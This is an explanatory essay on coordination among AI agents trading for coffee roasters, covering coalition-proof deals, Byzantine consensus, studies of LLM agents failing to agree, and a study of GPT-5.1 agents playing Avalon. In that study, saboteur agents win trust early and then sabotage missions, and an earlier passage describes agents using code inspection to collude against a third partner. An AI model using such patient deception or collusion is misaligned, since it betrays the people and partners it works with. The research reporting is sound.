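The partner's loss usually grows as the shipping date approaches, so the exit price should rise too. Sandholm and Lesser recommend rising prices for another reason, to stop agents from repeatedly leaving and rejoining. Each agent would also rather announce its decision last, because the other might leave first and pay. In their solution, the agents exchange encrypted decisions and reveal the keys only after both decisions have arrived.

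### When several members leave together

A joint plan also needs to keep groups of members from gaining by leaving together, a property Halpern calls resilience. Suppose three roasters share a container and each saves 2. A roaster that leaves alone saves nothing, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But any two of them could fill a smaller container and save 2.5 each, leaving the third with nothing.

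A strong equilibrium is resilient against groups of every size. The three-way order is not a strong equilibrium. Coalition-proof equilibrium is less demanding, because it need not withstand a group's deviation if some of the group would then gain by breaking away from that deviation.

Whether the three-way order is coalition-proof depends on whether A and B could cheat each other after leaving C. If neither could, their new deal would last, and the three-way order would fail this test too. Suppose instead that each could grab the best beans in a two-way order, while in the three-way order the third member would notice. If only one grabbed, it would get 3 and the other 1, and if both did, each would get 1.5. Both would grab, so each would end up with less than the 2 it gets in the three-way order. The three-way order is then coalition-proof, because A and B can't trust each other enough to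 leave C.

Software agents may be able to overcome that distrust. If A and B can sign a contract or read each other's code, they can ensure that both keep their own deal. Rivals with these tools should therefore check whether any group could gain by leaving a plan.

The roasters can't solve the problem by dividing the savings differently. To keep any pair from leaving, every pair would need at least 5 between them. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 15, which counts each roaster twice, so the total savings would have to be at least 7.5. The container saves only 6. The smaller deals are also unstable. If A and B leave with 2.5 each, C can offer A 3 and keep 2.

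An exit charge of more than 0.5 for each leaver would keep the three together. If A and B also put a weight of 0.5 on harming C, which would lose 2 if they left, each would gain another 1 by leaving, so the charge must be more than 1.5. The rules should require all three to agree to waive the charge, or A and B could vote to abolish it before leaving.

### Reaching agreement despite traitors

The members considered so far break the plan only when it serves their interests. A faulty or hostile member might do anything, including telling different members different things. Computer scientists call such members Byzantine, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

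*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) states the classical result for groups in which every member can communicate directly with every other and the honest members follow fixed rules. A method can guarantee agreement only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members, where B is the number of traitors. Four members can therefore tolerate one traitor, and seven can tolerate two. The honest members also need at least B + 1 rounds of messages to reach exact agreement.

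Three members can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose A tells B to use the northern port, and C tells B that A said to use the southern one. Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. The bound assumes that B has no proof of what A told C. If agents sign their messages digitally, C can show B what A sent, and a smaller share of honest members can be enough.

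Language models do much worse than the theory allows. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports hundreds of simulations in which agents had to settle on a number. The honest agents didn't care which number they chose, yet even without traitors they didn't reliably agree, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few traitors reduced success further. Most failures came from groups that stalled or ran out of time, not from traitors who subtly shifted the result.

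*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also found that agents failed to agree even in groups with enough honest members for a suitable method to guarantee agreement. Owners could avoid some of these failures by using ordinary software to count votes and pass messages, and language models only to propose plans.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) takes a step in this direction. In many earlier systems, one agent leads each round, so several malicious leaders in a row can delay a decision. In Jo's design, worker agents write answers at the same time, and evaluator agents score them independently. The system then combines the scores so as to limit the influence of any traitors. Taking the median is a simple way to do this. If three honest evaluators give an answer 8 out of 10 and a traitor gives it 0, the average falls to 6 but the median stays at 8.

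Jo reports that the design tolerated traitors and picked better answers. Rivals would find it harder to use, because honest evaluators can agree more easily on the quality of an answer than on which roaster should get the scarcest beans. Agreeing on a plan also does not make anyone carry it out, so members who would gain by breaking it need another reason to comply.

### Hidden saboteurs

Groups can also try to identify disloyal members before they do harm. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied this with *The Resistance: Avalon*, a game in which a loyal majority tries to complete missions that a few hidden saboteurs try to ruin. In the five-player version, the two saboteurs know each other, and Merlin, one of the three loyal players, knows who they both are.

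In each of up to five missions, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. Each team member then secretly supports or sabotages the mission, and a single saboteur can make it fail. The loyal side wins after three successes, unless the saboteurs then guess who Merlin is.

All the players ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In most of the 188 games, they carried notes from one game to the next. After each game, they learned everyone's role, and the experimenter dealt new roles at random.

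A saboteur can build trust by letting an early mission succeed, then sabotage a later one. The table shows how often this happened in five-player games with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Games with early loyalty, then sabotage |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 |
| High | 4 of 6 |
| Low, in the other sets of games | 27 of 76 |

More reasoning seems to have made patient deception more common, although the sample is small and high effort produced no more of it than medium effort. The prompts told saboteurs to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the results show that GPT-5.1 can use this tactic, not that it would choose to betray a partner. Ellawela doesn't report whether patient saboteurs won more often. Waiting helps the loyal side in Avalon, because each successful mission gives it one of the three it needs.

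Memory of earlier games may have helped the loyal side a little, though the difference could be chance. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, saboteurs won 48 games when the agents had no such memory and 40 when they did.

### The cost of suspicion

The agents also used their memories in a way that probably hurt loyal players. In a series of 50 games, Ellawela counted the favourable words in the agents' notes about one another. Over the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on mission teams, while the two with the worst got 103.

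Roles were random and every player ran on the same model, so a bad reputation was weak evidence of whether a player was loyal in the current game. It partly reflected the roles the player had drawn in earlier games. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal, and never after games in which he was a saboteur. One agent warned the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Ellawela doesn't report how many of the players left off the teams were loyal, so we can't tell from the results how much harm this suspicion did.

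In the roasters' exchange, suppose 10% of the agents on the importer's platform are cheats, and a monitor flags 70% of the cheats and 10% of the honest agents. Out of 100 agents, it flags seven cheats and nine honest ones. If the others refuse to deal with any agent it flags, they exclude most of the cheats but an even larger number of honest agents.

Whether they should refuse depends on how much a cheat could take. An agent that exchanges everything at once gains 40 from an honest partner and loses 60 to a cheat, so it should deal only with partners at least 60% likely to be honest. The flagged agents are just below that threshold, at 56%. If the agents split the exchange into ten parts, an agent can lose no more than 6 to a cheat, and the required probability falls to 13%. The honest agents can then keep dealing with every agent the monitor flags and drop only those that fail to deliver.
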